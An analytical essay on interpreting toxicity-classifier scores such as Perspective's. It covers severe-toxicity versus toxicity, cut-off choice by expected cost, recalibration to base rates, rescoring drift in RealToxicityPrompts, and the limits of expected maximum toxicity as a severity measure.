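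The severe-toxicity score also corrects some of the reversals that unequal spread causes. In the previous section, a mild but clear insult (S = 1, σ = 0.5) got a toxicity score of 0.98, while a much graver text that readers understood in very different ways (S = 3, σ = 6) got 0.69. Their severe-toxicity scores are 0.02 and 0.57, which is the right order, because the two texts lie on opposite sides of the second threshold.

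Scores can also rank two texts in the wrong order when both are above the severity threshold. A tirade that everyone understands, with S = 2.65 and σ = 0.5, gets a severe-toxicity score of 0.90. A veiled threat with S = 3 and σ = 4 gets 0.60, although the typical reader finds it worse. The tirade scores higher only because readers agree more about how severe it is.

### Reading the two scores together

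The two scores reveal more as a pair than either does alone, provided that they describe the same raters and that everyone who calls a text severely toxic also counts as calling it toxic. Write T for the share who call it toxic and V for the share who call it severely toxic. Give each reader's answer a rating of 2 for "very toxic", 1 for "toxic" and 0 for anything else. A "very toxic" answer adds 1 to the count behind T and 1 to the count behind V, while a "toxic" answer adds 1 to the first count only. So

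average rating = T + V

The ratio V / T is the share of objectors who consider the text severely toxic. If T is 0.8 and V is 0.2, that share is a quarter and the average rating is 1.0. The ratio is undefined when nobody objects, as with the two real comments above, and it means little when T is very small.

Here is what the pair gives for some of the texts from the previous section, including "Lovely wooden porch you have", the remark that only 30% of readers recognised as a threat of arson:

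| Text | T | V | T + V | V / T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, clear insult (S = 1, σ = 0.5) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Grave text, readers far apart (S = 3, σ = 6) | 0.69 | 0.57 | 1.26 | 0.82 |
| The porch remark | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Borderline rudeness (S = −0.23, σ = 1) | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

The last two rows have the same toxicity score but very different ratios. Few people object strongly to borderline rudeness. Most of those who object to the porch remark think it is very bad, which suggests they know something the other readers don't. A middling toxicity score with a high ratio is a good reason for a moderator to find out why readers disagree.

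The average rating still puts the mild insult above the porch remark, which most people who knew the background would consider absurd. The problem is the 0-1-2 scale, which treats "very toxic" as only twice as bad as "toxic". If "toxic" counts as 1 and "very toxic" as b, the average becomes T + (b − 1)V, and the porch remark ranks above the insult once b is slightly above 3. The value of b can't be calculated from the scores, so somebody has to decide how much worse "very toxic" is than "toxic", and the ranking may depend on that decision.

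In principle the pair can even separate severity from disagreement, which a single score can't. If perceptions follow the normal distribution and σ is the same at both thresholds, applying the inverse of Φ to T gives S/σ, and applying it to V gives (S − 2)/σ. Call the results z₁ and z₂. Then

σ = 2 / (z₁ − z₂) and S = σz₁

For the second text in the table, z₁ is 0.50 and z₂ is 0.17, which recovers σ = 6 and S = 3. But a small error in T can change the result a lot. If the classifier returned 0.64 for T instead of 0.69, with V still at 0.57, the result would be roughly σ = 11 and S = 3.9. The method also fails for the clearest and worst texts, because no classifier can estimate T accurately enough when the true value is 0.999. The calculation is better used as a rough sign of disagreement than as a measurement of severity.

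Because the labels overlap in this way, some common uses of the severe-toxicity attribute have no effect. aiXamine, a set of safety tests for language models, gives a model prompts that invite harmful answers and flags a response as unsafe if any of six Perspective attributes scores above 0.5. If the severe-toxicity score can't exceed the toxicity score, any response above 0.5 on the first is also above 0.5 on the second, so checking severe toxicity as well can't change the verdict. A response flagged for mild rudeness also counts as much as one flagged for severe abuse.

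### When classifier outputs break these rules

The identities hold exactly for the raters' answers but not necessarily for a classifier's estimates of them. A classifier usually estimates each attribute separately, so it can give a comment a higher score for severe toxicity than for toxicity unless its designers build in a constraint. Under the nested labels, every reader who rates a comment severely toxic also counts as rating it toxic, so at least one of those scores must be wrong as an estimate of the share of readers.

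Rescaling can push the severe-toxicity score above the toxicity score even if the underlying model is perfect. Suppose a developer normalises each attribute separately against a balanced dataset, in which half the comments carry the label, much as Jigsaw did with Perspective's output. If 8% of comments in the original collection are toxic and 1% are severely toxic, this multiplies the odds of "toxic" by 92/8, or 11.5, and the odds of "severely toxic" by 99. A comment with a true 30% chance of being labelled toxic and a 5% chance of being labelled severely toxic would then score 0.83 for toxicity and 0.84 for severe toxicity. Adding the scores would give an average rating of 1.67 instead of the correct 0.35, and dividing the second by the first would imply that more than 100% of the raters who find the comment toxic also find it severely toxic.

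A classifier trained on the majority labels in the Wikipedia data estimates the chance that most raters would choose each label. Adding its toxicity and severe-toxicity scores therefore doesn't reliably give the average rating, and dividing the second by the first doesn't reliably give the share of objectors who consider the comment severe. If 60% of a very large panel called a comment toxic, including the 40% of the panel who called it severely toxic, the labels would be 1 for toxic and 0 for severely toxic. Their sum would be 1 and their ratio 0. With toxic counted as 1 and severely toxic as 2, the average rating would also be 1, but only by coincidence, and two-thirds of the objectors would consider the comment severe. If only 10% of the panel called it severely toxic, the labels would be the same but the average rating would be 0.7.

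Uncertainty distorts the scores less, at least for the sum T + V. If a classifier can't distinguish several comments and returns their average scores for each, T + V is still their average rating. The ratio then describes all the objections to those comments taken together, and may not fit any single comment.

Anyone who wants to use the pair should therefore recalibrate both scores against answers from the same raters, then count how often V exceeds T. Ordinary error is likely to cause a few small violations. If there are many, the sum and the ratio aren't safe to use.

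### Whether the attributes are redundant

Severe toxicity might add nothing in practice if it always rises and falls with ordinary toxicity, and some evidence suggests the attributes do move together. In *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, Lasser, Herderich and colleagues (2023) scored about 1.15 million tweets from German political discussions between 2015 and 2018 on five Perspective attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, profanity, insult and identity attack. The median correlation between attributes was 0.85, and the range was 0.56 to 0.96. All five also loaded on one factor, so a single underlying dimension could account for most of what they had in common. Lasser and colleagues averaged the five into one toxicity score for each tweet.

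A correlation of this size doesn't show that the severe-toxicity score is redundant. For example, seven texts could have perceived severities of −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, all with σ = 1, so that they differ along only one dimension, severity. The correlation between the two scores would be 0.81, close to the median for the German tweets. Yet only the severe-toxicity score would usefully separate the two most severe texts, giving them 0.84 and 0.98 where the toxicity score gives 0.999 and 0.99997.

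Correlations between toxicity and severe-toxicity scores in a large collection mostly reflect the many ordinary texts, but the argument for using a severe-toxicity score depends on the few extreme ones. A better test would be to take only tweets with toxicity scores above, say, 0.9 and check whether the severe-toxicity score predicts which ones people find worse. The correlations are also based on classifier outputs, and a classifier may treat the two attributes as more alike than human readers would.

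Lasser and colleagues averaged the attributes to get a general measure of how a discussion was going, which they set beside their own hate-speech classifier. The average was reasonable for that purpose but would be a poor measure of severity. An average of only T and V could at least be interpreted as half the average rating. Including profanity raises the score for friendly swearing, which the severe-toxicity attribute is supposed to ignore. The five attributes also leave out threat, so a threat in clean language could get a lower average than friendly swearing.

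### A study that preferred ordinary toxicity

*Towards Safer Social Media Platforms*, a 2025 study of language models as moderators, considered the severe-toxicity attribute but rejected it. The researchers argue that most of its values are close to zero, so a few extreme cases could dominate and make comparisons between models less informative. They call ordinary toxicity a "broader and better-calibrated measure of harmful language" and note that moderation benchmarks use it more often. They then use ordinary toxicity to "stratify evaluation by severity" and to analyse errors.

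They are right about the distribution, as the 13 comments in Civil Comments show. Their choice is also defensible for analysing errors on everyday material, because a score that is near zero for almost every text can't show much about where a moderator misjudges ordinary rudeness.

A score used to sort texts by severity should be near zero for most texts, because severe texts are rare. The toxicity score is spread more evenly because ordinary texts vary in how likely they are to be judged toxic, and it gives the worst texts similar scores near the top of its range. In the model with σ = 1, every text with S above 1.28 has a toxicity score above 0.9, so a "most severe" group chosen by that cutoff includes both unpleasant remarks and death threats.

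Good calibration is not enough to justify choosing either score. If readers almost never call anything severe, a severe-toxicity score can be almost always near zero and still be perfectly calibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated toxicity score would only be a good estimate of how many people object.

At the cut-off the study used, Perspective's scores also gave almost no information about whether a YouTube video was harmful, so they were unlikely to show how harmful it was. The main test set had equal numbers of harmful and harmless videos, which the models judged by their titles, and the harms included clickbait, gambling and dangerous stunts as well as hate. Perspective flagged 98% of the harmful videos and about 97% of the harmless ones, a precision of 50.2%. This does limited damage to the study's findings, because it reports results by model and dataset rather than by severity, and the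 scores played no part in the models' decisions.

A researcher with the same problem could use both attributes. The toxicity score would separate out texts that few people object to, and the severe-toxicity score would then divide the rest into groups by rank, so it wouldn't matter if even the highest scores were low. If the top group were too small for comparing models, the researcher would need to collect more severe texts. People would still need to read a sample from each group to confirm that the groups differ in severity.

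### The choice that Discourse offered

Discourse offered forum administrators a plugin that sent posts to Perspective and could use the scores to ask an author to reconsider before posting or to flag published posts for moderators. Administrators chose between a "standard" model and one called "severe toxicity (experimental)". Discourse explained the difference with an example post in which someone uses an obscenity to emphasize that he loves his friend. With the default settings, the standard model would flag the post but the severe model would not.

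Discourse suggested a high cut-off of 0.9 for administrators who wanted fewer mistakes from the standard model, and said that 0.7 was reasonable for the severe one. The severe model flags fewer posts even at this lower cut-off. In the two-threshold model with σ = 1, a toxicity score above 0.9 requires a perceived severity above 1.28, while a severe-toxicity score above 0.7 requires one above 2.52. An administrator who switched to the severe model and left the cut-off at 0.9 would flag only posts above 3.28, and might mistake the drop in flags for an improvement in users' behaviour.

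The explanation of the settings given to administrators also contained the misreading. One sentence described the score as a "confidence level" and included the claim that "a score of 1 means extremely toxic". "Confidence level" is roughly right for both models, but the claim about a score of 1 is wrong for both. It does more harm with the standard model, where a common insult can score close to 1.

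The plugin had separate cut-offs for its two actions but only one model setting, so administrators couldn't use a different attribute for each action, even though the actions call for different ones. Asking an author to reconsider causes little inconvenience and suits ordinary rudeness, for which the standard model works better. Moderators have limited time, so a forum that wanted them to see the worst abuse first would have done better to give them the severe-toxicity score.

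## Setting a cut-off such as 0.5

A cut-off turns a score into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a forum hides a post or a researcher counts a comment as toxic. Benchmarks for language models usually set the cut-off at 0.5, which looks like the middle of a scale from harmless to terrible.

In the threshold model from the previous sections, the calibrated share of readers who would call a text toxic reaches 0.5 when the typical reader finds the text only just bad enough to count as toxic. A mild insult and a death threat are both past that point. So 0.5 is not the middle of a severity scale, and no other toxicity score marks the line between mild and serious.

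### Values in use

Nogara, Pierri and colleagues write in *Toxic Bias* (2024) that the toxicity score "does not have a meaning in absolute terms" and that researchers generally set the cut-off between 0.5 and 0.7. Some people have used cut-offs outside that range, and people have given very different reasons for their choices.

Most benchmarks use 0.5 because earlier ones did. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) used it to stay comparable with RealToxicityPrompts. It points out that the RealToxicityPrompts paper counts a score of exactly 0.5 as toxic but its code does not. This hardly matters for a classifier, which rarely returns exactly 0.5, but it matters a great deal for human labels, because a comment's four raters often split two against two.

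Several studies took their cut-off from Perspective's documentation but used different numbers. *Toxicity Begets Toxicity* (2025), a study of political podcasts, used 0.7 and cited the documentation's advice on supporting human moderators. *The Constant in HATE* (2024), a study of Reddit, used 0.75, also citing the documentation's recommendation. Vidgen and colleagues describe 0.8 as the value Perspective recommended. The advice may have changed over the years or differed between uses. Advice for moderators is meant for settings where a person looks at each flagged comment, which doesn't happen when a researcher counts podcast segments. The podcast researchers checked their cut-off with GPT-4o, which rated 86% of the segments above 0.7 as toxic. But they checked only flagged segments, so they could not tell how many toxic segments the cut-off had missed.

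Other researchers tested cut-offs against human labels:

- *Sadness, Anger, or Anxiety* (2023) tried values in steps of 0.1 on replies from Twitter and chose 0.6, which agreed with the manual labels 95% of the time.
- *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) settled on 0.531 after tuning on 600 labelled tweets. This value balanced precision, the share of flagged tweets that are toxic, against recall, the share of toxic tweets that get flagged.
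- *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and looked at precision alone.

*Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* took its cut-off of 0.6 from earlier literature and got consistent results when it repeated its analyses of user participation with a lower value. *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (2023) classed a comment as toxic if it met a cut-off of 0.8 on any of six attributes. It acknowledged that this "can be considered arbitrary" and tested values from 0.2 to 0.9. Coral, which makes comment software for news organisations, also set 0.8 as its default. Many papers give no reason for their cut-off, and Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often don't report the value.

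None of these reasons is about how bad the texts above the cut-off are. The most useful advice was in the GitHub thread about Detoxify, where someone replied that 0.7 is a good starting point but that the choice depends on one's tolerance for false positives and false negatives. A formula can express that tolerance.

### The cost rule

Let p be the calibrated probability that a text is toxic. Flagging a text that isn't toxic costs C_false, perhaps because an author loses a harmless post. Leaving up a text that is toxic costs C_miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, then

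expected cost of flagging = (1 − p) × C_false

expected cost of not flagging = p × C_miss

Flagging is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Severity enters through C_miss. The more harm a missed text would do, the lower the cut-off should be. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so we can set C_false to 1:

| Case | C_miss | Cut-off |
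|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes are equally bad | 1 | 1 / 2 = 0.5 |
| Grave threat | 19 | 1 / 20 = 0.05 |
| Mild insult | 0.25 | 1 / 1.25 = 0.8 |

So 0.5 is the right cut-off only if missing a toxic text is exactly as bad as flagging a harmless one.

Suppose a forum receives a possible threat with p = 0.3 and a probable insult with p = 0.75. The expected loss for the threat is 5.7 if the forum leaves it up and 0.7 if it flags it. For the insult, the expected loss is 0.19 if the forum leaves it up and 0.25 if it flags it. The forum should flag the threat and leave the insult up. A cut-off of 0.5 does the opposite in both cases, for a total expected loss of 5.95 instead of 0.89. No single cut-off can flag the threat and leave the insult up, because the threat has the lower probability. To get both right, the forum would need an estimate of severity for each text, which is why some filters use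 a separate severity score.

The rule also requires p to be the probability of whatever makes a miss harmful. For a threat, that is the chance that the sender means it. A toxicity score estimates the chance that a reader would call the text toxic, which can be very different. In the earlier example, 41% of readers would call "Lovely wooden porch you have" toxic, but that is little evidence of whether the sender is planning arson. The share of readers who find a comment toxic can be used directly as p if the losses fall on the readers, so that each reader who finds the comment toxic loses C_miss by seeing it and each of the others loses C_false if it is removed.

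C_false depends on what happens to a flagged text. In Coral's *Toxic Comments*, a guide to its Talk software, a commenter whose draft exceeds the cut-off gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still exceeds the cut-off, Talk holds it until a moderator reviews it. A mistaken warning delays the commenter by a few seconds, while a mistaken hold may keep the comment out of the conversation for hours. If we set C_false at 0.1 for a warning and 1 for a hold, a mild insult with C_miss = 0.25 justifies a warning above 0.29 but a hold only above 0.8. Talk uses the same cut-off for both. Coral's *talk plugin toxic comments*, which documents the settings, states that a comment above the cut-off "will be rejected", so an administrator who read only that page would overestimate C_false.

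Choosing a cut-off by testing it on labelled data still involves a judgement about how much each kind of mistake matters. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so choosing 0.6 on that basis, as *Sadness, Anger, or Anxiety* does, treats missing a death threat as no worse than flagging a joke. Choosing by precision alone gives no weight to misses.

### What a higher cut-off selects

Raising a cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 keeps the texts that readers most agree are toxic, which are not necessarily the most severe. Among the examples from earlier sections, the porch remark scored 0.41, the grave text that readers understood in very different ways scored 0.69, and the mild but clear insult scored 0.98. A cut-off of 0.4 catches all three, 0.5 misses the porch remark, and 0.7 also misses the grave text, leaving only the mild insult. A higher cut-off reliably selects more severe texts only if readers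 disagree about all of them to a similar extent.

*Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* acknowledges that its cut-off, chosen for precision, will underestimate the total number of toxic comments. That is a reasonable trade-off when the aim is to be sure that the accounts labeled toxic really are. But the comments it misses are those with lower scores, which probably include a disproportionate number of veiled threats and coded insults.

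A higher cut-off selects comments that are more likely to be toxic, and this can also look like an effect of severity. When the Wikipedia researchers checked how toxic comments affected an editor's probability of leaving the project, they found that higher cut-offs "lead to more extreme results". This could happen even if severity made no difference. Suppose that every truly toxic comment raises the chance of leaving by 10 percentage points, regardless of severity, and that harmless comments have no effect. If half of the flagged comments are truly toxic, the average effect is 5 points. If a higher cut-off raises that share to 90%, the average effect is 9 points. The higher-scoring comments on Wikipedia may well have been more severe too, but the scores alone aren't enough to separate these two explanations.

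### Why the scale shifts with the data

The cost rule needs a calibrated probability, and Perspective's raw score usually isn't one. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, but real collections contain far fewer toxic texts. In the 1.25 million Civil Comments that Yue and Vance studied, 7.6% were toxic according to at least half of their raters.

Bayes' rule gives the correction. In a half-toxic dataset, a calibrated score of s means that the odds of a text being toxic are s / (1 − s). Suppose that toxic texts in a new collection resemble those in the balanced dataset, that non-toxic texts do too, and that only the proportions differ. If the toxic share is π, then

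odds that the text is toxic = s / (1 − s) × π / (1 − π)

With π = 0.08, the factor π / (1 − π) is 0.087. A score of 0.5 has odds of 1 × 0.087, or a probability of 8%, the same as for a text picked at random from the collection. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9 × 0.087 = 0.78, or a probability of about 44%. The last column below gives the cost ratio for which each raw score would be the right cut-off:

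| Raw score | Probability that the text is toxic | C_miss / C_false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 11.5 |
| 0.6 | 12% | 7.7 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 4.9 |
| 0.8 | 26% | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 44% | 1.3 |
| 0.92 | 50% | 1 |

If a forum with this mix of comments flags everything with a raw score above 0.5, it therefore acts as if missing a toxic comment were 11.5 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. To apply the cut-offs of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.8 from the cost rule, it would have to set its raw-score cut-offs at 0.38, 0.92 and 0.98, respectively.

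Two measurements roughly agree with the table. Among the tweets to British election candidates, a raw score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of about 0.2. Kumar and colleagues found that their participants agreed only 45% of the time about comments that Perspective rated 90% likely to be toxic. In their data, no raw score made a comment more likely to be toxic than benign. The match may be partly luck, since neither collection necessarily contained 8% toxic texts.

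The share of toxic comments also affects precision. Suppose a cut-off catches 50% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Then 96% of flagged comments are toxic in a test set that is half toxic, compared with 68% in a collection where 8% of comments are toxic. The Reddit study mentions a related limitation. The public dataset it used to choose a cut-off deliberately included fewer non-toxic comments than a random sample would.

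The formula fails when more than the proportions differ. Perspective gave German tweets about Covid vaccines a median score of 0.132, but only 0.012 after Nogara and colleagues machine-translated them into English. Scores for Italian tweets hardly changed when they were translated in the same way, which suggests that the drop was not due to translation softening the tweets. On average, moderation by score would have removed four times as many tweets in German as in English translation. A site with readers in both languages would need a separate cut-off for each language.

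Language models used as classifiers have their own scales. When Yue and Vance applied a cut-off of 0.5 to the scores from Qwen2.5-7B, one of the open models they tested, the model flagged 57% of the comments, although the raters had found only 7.6% toxic. One remedy is to raise the cut-off until the model flags as many comments as the raters did. This gets the total right, but the model may still flag the wrong comments.

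### Recalibration on new labels

A more reliable remedy is to recalibrate the scores on the texts being studied, as Vidgen and colleagues did with the election tweets in 2020. Their procedure works for any classifier. People label a sample of the texts using the classifier's own definition of toxicity. They can draw the sample evenly from the score range without biasing the recalibration curve, because the curve describes how often texts with a given score are toxic, which doesn't depend on how common that score is in the sample.

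The result depends on who does the labelling. One annotator called 12 of 1,000 tweets toxic, while another called 103 of the same tweets toxic. Still, all five annotators' labels gave curves well below Perspective's raw scores. The curve was less certain at raw scores between about 0.5 and 0.8, where annotators disagreed more and where most of the cut-offs in use lie.

Vidgen and colleagues also showed that a small change in the cut-off can greatly change a finding. Ivan Lewis, one of the candidates, received about 3,700 tweets during the campaign. Lowering the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.7 raised the number counted as abusive from two to ten, and changed when the abuse seemed to happen. For Diane Abbott, who received 126,000 tweets, a cut-off of 0.8 and the recalibrated probabilities gave similar timelines.

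One recommended alternative to counting texts above a cut-off is to add up their calibrated probabilities. Fifty tweets with a probability of 0.2 each then count as about ten toxic tweets, whereas a cut-off of 0.5 would count none. The sum is a better estimate of how many toxic tweets someone received, but it doesn't measure how bad they were. Fifty possible mild jibes at 0.2 each have the same total as ten death threats at 1.0 each.

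The curve is now of historical interest because it describes the version of Perspective that Jigsaw ran in 2020, for tweets from one election. Vidgen and colleagues understood that Jigsaw had calibrated Perspective mainly to keep 0.8 useful as a cut-off when the model changed.

### Rescoring RealToxicityPrompts

Pozzobon and colleagues tested how stable the scores were at 0.5. RealToxicityPrompts consists of about 100,000 sentences from web pages, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Its creators scored them before September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues sent the same texts to Perspective again in February 2023:

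| | Original scores | Scores from February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts (above 0.5) | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average score of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of toxic prompts fell by 46% according to these counts, though the paper reports 49%. About 10,000 prompts became non-toxic, and only 232 became toxic. If the new version had changed individual scores without an overall shift, we would expect many prompts to move in each direction. The imbalance suggests that Perspective's scores fell as a whole, which moved many prompts below the cut-off.

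The shift also changed comparisons between language models. HELM gives each model 1,000 of these prompts, collects five continuations for each, and reports the share that score above the cut-off. Its "toxicity probability" metric uses the same cut-off. HELM had scored its 37 models at different times and kept the old results. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the continuations in April 2023, the share changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7% to 9.0% toxic continuations and rose from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped three places although its own share stayed at 10.1%. Many models had such similar shares that small changes in the scores reordered them.

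The texts were identical, so the 10,000 prompts that stopped being "toxic" had not become any milder. The classifier had changed its estimate of how likely readers were to call the texts toxic. The newer estimates may have been better, or Jigsaw may have adjusted the scale. The scores for threat and severe toxicity, the attributes most closely connected with severity, shifted even more than the toxicity score.

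Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore old texts before comparing them with new ones and to publish the date of scoring. Once Perspective closes, researchers will be able to follow only the second piece of advice. To compare old and new models, they will have to score both models' texts with another classifier.

### Moving the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.8

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) varies the cut-off while keeping the classifier fixed. It presents a program that calculates bounds on the probability that a language model will give an unacceptable response to a prompt. The program explores the possible responses, starting with the most likely, and adds up the probabilities of those that fail a test. For toxicity, a response fails if Detoxify scores it, or any opening part of it, at or above the cut-off. In the main experiments, a prompt counts as risky if the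 failing responses have a combined probability of more than 10%.

In an earlier version of the experiment, they tried four cut-offs on 318 of the most toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, each combined with instructions meant to provoke toxic language. The table shows how many prompts were risky for each model:

| Model | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 251 | 246 | 242 | 227 |
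| Llama-3.1-8B | 243 | 232 | 226 | 201 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 245 | 241 | 238 | 230 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest change was 42 prompts, for Llama, and Wadhwa and colleagues report that no model moved into a different risk band. The broad finding that three models were risky on most prompts and one on none didn't depend on the cut-off, but the exact ranking did. Gemma had the most risky prompts at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, while Qwen2.5 had the most at 0.8.

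The counts were probably stable because the prompts were so extreme. When a model responds to them with obvious abuse, Detoxify gives the response a probability near 1, so it passes a cut-off of 0.8 as easily as one of 0.4. A prompt also counts as risky as long as failing responses account for just over a tenth of the probability. Counts for ordinary material with more middling scores can be far more sensitive to the cut-off. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced Llama's count of risky prompts by 17%, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 removed 80% of the tweets to Ivan Lewis that had counted as toxic.

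Stable counts show that the classifier gave high toxicity probabilities to most of the responses it flagged, but nobody graded how severe those responses were. A model that answered every prompt with crude swearing could have the same number of risky prompts at every cut-off as one that answered with detailed threats. For Llama, 42 prompts no longer counted as risky at 0.8 because too little of the probability fell on responses that Detoxify scored that highly, but some responses to those prompts may have been among the worst.

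## Summarising a model's outputs with expected maximum toxicity

A language model usually responds differently each time it gets the same prompt, so one response is weak evidence of how it behaves. Researchers therefore score many responses to many prompts and summarise the scores in one or two figures, most commonly expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability. Both figures summarise probabilities, but people often describe expected maximum toxicity as a measure of how bad a model's worst outputs are.

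### Two metrics from RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced both metrics in *RealToxicityPrompts*, a study of how easily language models produce toxic text when nobody asks for it. They chose 100,000 sentences, in equal numbers from each quarter of Perspective's score range, and used the first half of each as a prompt. Each model continued every prompt 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time, and Perspective scored every continuation, producing about 2.5 million scores per model.

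Let s_ij be the score of continuation j of prompt i, with k continuations per prompt and N prompts. Let M_i be the highest score for prompt i. Then

M_i = max(s_i1, s_i2, …, s_ik)

expected maximum toxicity = (M_1 + M_2 + … + M_N) / N

toxicity probability = (number of prompts with M_i ≥ 0.5) / N

If three prompts have highest scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the expected maximum toxicity is 0.6 and the toxicity probability is two thirds.

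Gehman and colleagues first explain that Jigsaw had calibrated Perspective, so that they could interpret a score "as a probability of toxicity". The misreading enters when they introduce the metrics and write that the higher the expected maximum, "the more toxic we expect the worst-case generations to be". An average of probabilities is still a probability, so a higher expected maximum means that Perspective gave a higher probability, on average, that readers would call the highest-scoring continuation toxic. The change of meaning is easy to miss because it is natural to call the highest-scoring output the worst one, and "worst" usually means most harmful.

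Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability are both calculated from the same N maximum scores, one for each prompt. The first is the average of those scores and the second is the share that reach 0.5, so each constrains the other. A toxicity probability of 0.88, for example, is possible only if the expected maximum is between 0.44 and 0.94. RealToxicityPrompts nevertheless describes the metrics as two axes, one for how toxic the worst outputs are and one for how often a model produces toxic text. Neither metric uses the other 24 scores for a prompt, and neither contains information about severity.

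### The results for GPT-2

The main results are for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and for several attempts to make it less toxic:

| Version of GPT-2 | k | Expected maximum: toxic prompts | Expected maximum: non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability: toxic prompts | Toxicity probability: non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| With a list of banned words | 25 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
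| With further training on non-toxic web text | 25 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| With PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it writes | 10 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

The first row shows that, for toxic prompts, the highest score among GPT-2's 25 continuations of each prompt averaged 0.75, and 88% of the prompts led to at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more. These figures don't show that GPT-2's worst outputs were "75% toxic", or that they were worse than those of a model with an expected maximum of 0.6.

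Further training reduced the two figures to 0.57 and 59%, so fewer prompts led to text that Perspective scored as likely to strike readers as toxic. Nobody measured whether the remaining toxic text was milder. In one published example, it may have been more severe. The prompt began "These idiots will not stop until they make you rage". GPT-2's continuation mentioned "parasites" and described women as "stupid", and it scored 0.838. A version steered away from toxic vocabulary wrote that it was time for "both of them to be stabbed", which scored 0.608. The second continuation then turns to a question about The Flash, so some readers might not take it seriously, but many would consider a call for a stabbing worse than the insults.

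Three members of the team checked Perspective against their own judgement. Their judgements of toxicity correlated with its scores at 0.83 on 100 web documents and 0.65 on 100 texts written by GPT-2. Squaring these figures suggests that the scores accounted for about 69% of the variation in their judgements of web text but only 42% for GPT-2's text, which is the kind the benchmark measures. The check also used a general sample, whereas the metrics depend entirely on each prompt's highest-scoring output.

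### Equal maximums, unequal severity

Suppose one model's highest-scoring response to every prompt is a plain insult, and another model's is a death threat. If all of these responses score 0.95, both models have an expected maximum toxicity of 0.95 and a toxicity probability of 1.

Something similar happened with CTRL, another model in the study. Gehman and colleagues printed its highest-scoring continuations of four prompts that Perspective rated as harmless. One continuation, a threat to rape and mutilate a woman, scored 0.955, and another, a complaint about "patriarchal bullshit", scored 0.956. The metric averages the highest score for each prompt, so it includes both of these. If CTRL had produced a complaint scoring 0.956 instead of the threat, its expected maximum toxicity would have been very slightly higher.

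### Many middling scores

Now suppose that all 25 responses to a prompt score 0.2. The maximum is 0.2, and the prompt adds nothing to the toxicity probability. But if the scores are calibrated and each response is toxic or not independently of the others, the chance that at least one is toxic is

1 − 0.8²⁵ = 0.996

On average, 5 of the first model's 25 responses would be toxic. Suppose a second model gives one response scoring 0.9 and 24 scoring 0. Its maximum is 0.9 and the prompt counts as toxic, but it would average only 0.9 toxic responses. The second model looks far worse on both metrics, although the first would produce more than five times as many toxic responses.

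Independence is a strong assumption here because responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. If the 25 responses were near copies, they would all be toxic or all be harmless, and the chance of at least one toxic response would be 20%. Without assuming independence, we can still say that

highest score ≤ chance that at least one response is toxic ≤ sum of the scores

If the scores are calibrated, expected maximum toxicity is a lower bound on the average probability that a set of k responses includes a toxic one.

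Taking the maximum also tends to select responses that the classifier has wrongly given high scores. Suppose a model never writes anything toxic, but the classifier mistakenly gives 1% of the model's responses a score of at least 0.5. With 25 responses per prompt and independent mistakes, the model's toxicity probability would be 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%.

### More outputs, higher maximums

Expected maximum toxicity rises with the number of responses, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that all k scores are below some value x is xᵏ, and from this it follows that the average maximum is k / (k + 1):

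| Responses per prompt (k) | Expected maximum toxicity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.91 |
| 25 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

The only change between k = 3 and k = 25 was that the researcher sampled more responses, but someone who read these figures as severity would conclude that the model's worst behaviour had become much worse. Sampling more responses does make a rare, severe one more likely to appear, but the metric would rise in the same way if every response were a mild insult.

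Expected maximum toxicity rises a lot as a model generates more texts, even though real scores are not evenly spread. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, its expected maximum was 0.44 with 25 texts and 0.65 with 100. Most of the five models Gehman and colleagues tested passed 0.9 within 1,000 texts.

### From a rate per output to a rate per prompt

Toxicity probability rises with k too. If each response has a chance p of reaching the cut-off, the chance that at least one of k does so is

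1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 4.2% and k = 25, the chance of at least one toxic response is about 66%. Someone who mistook this for the chance that a given response is toxic would overestimate that chance almost sixteenfold.

The formula assumes that p is the same for every prompt. Real prompts vary a great deal, and the same average rate can then produce very different results:

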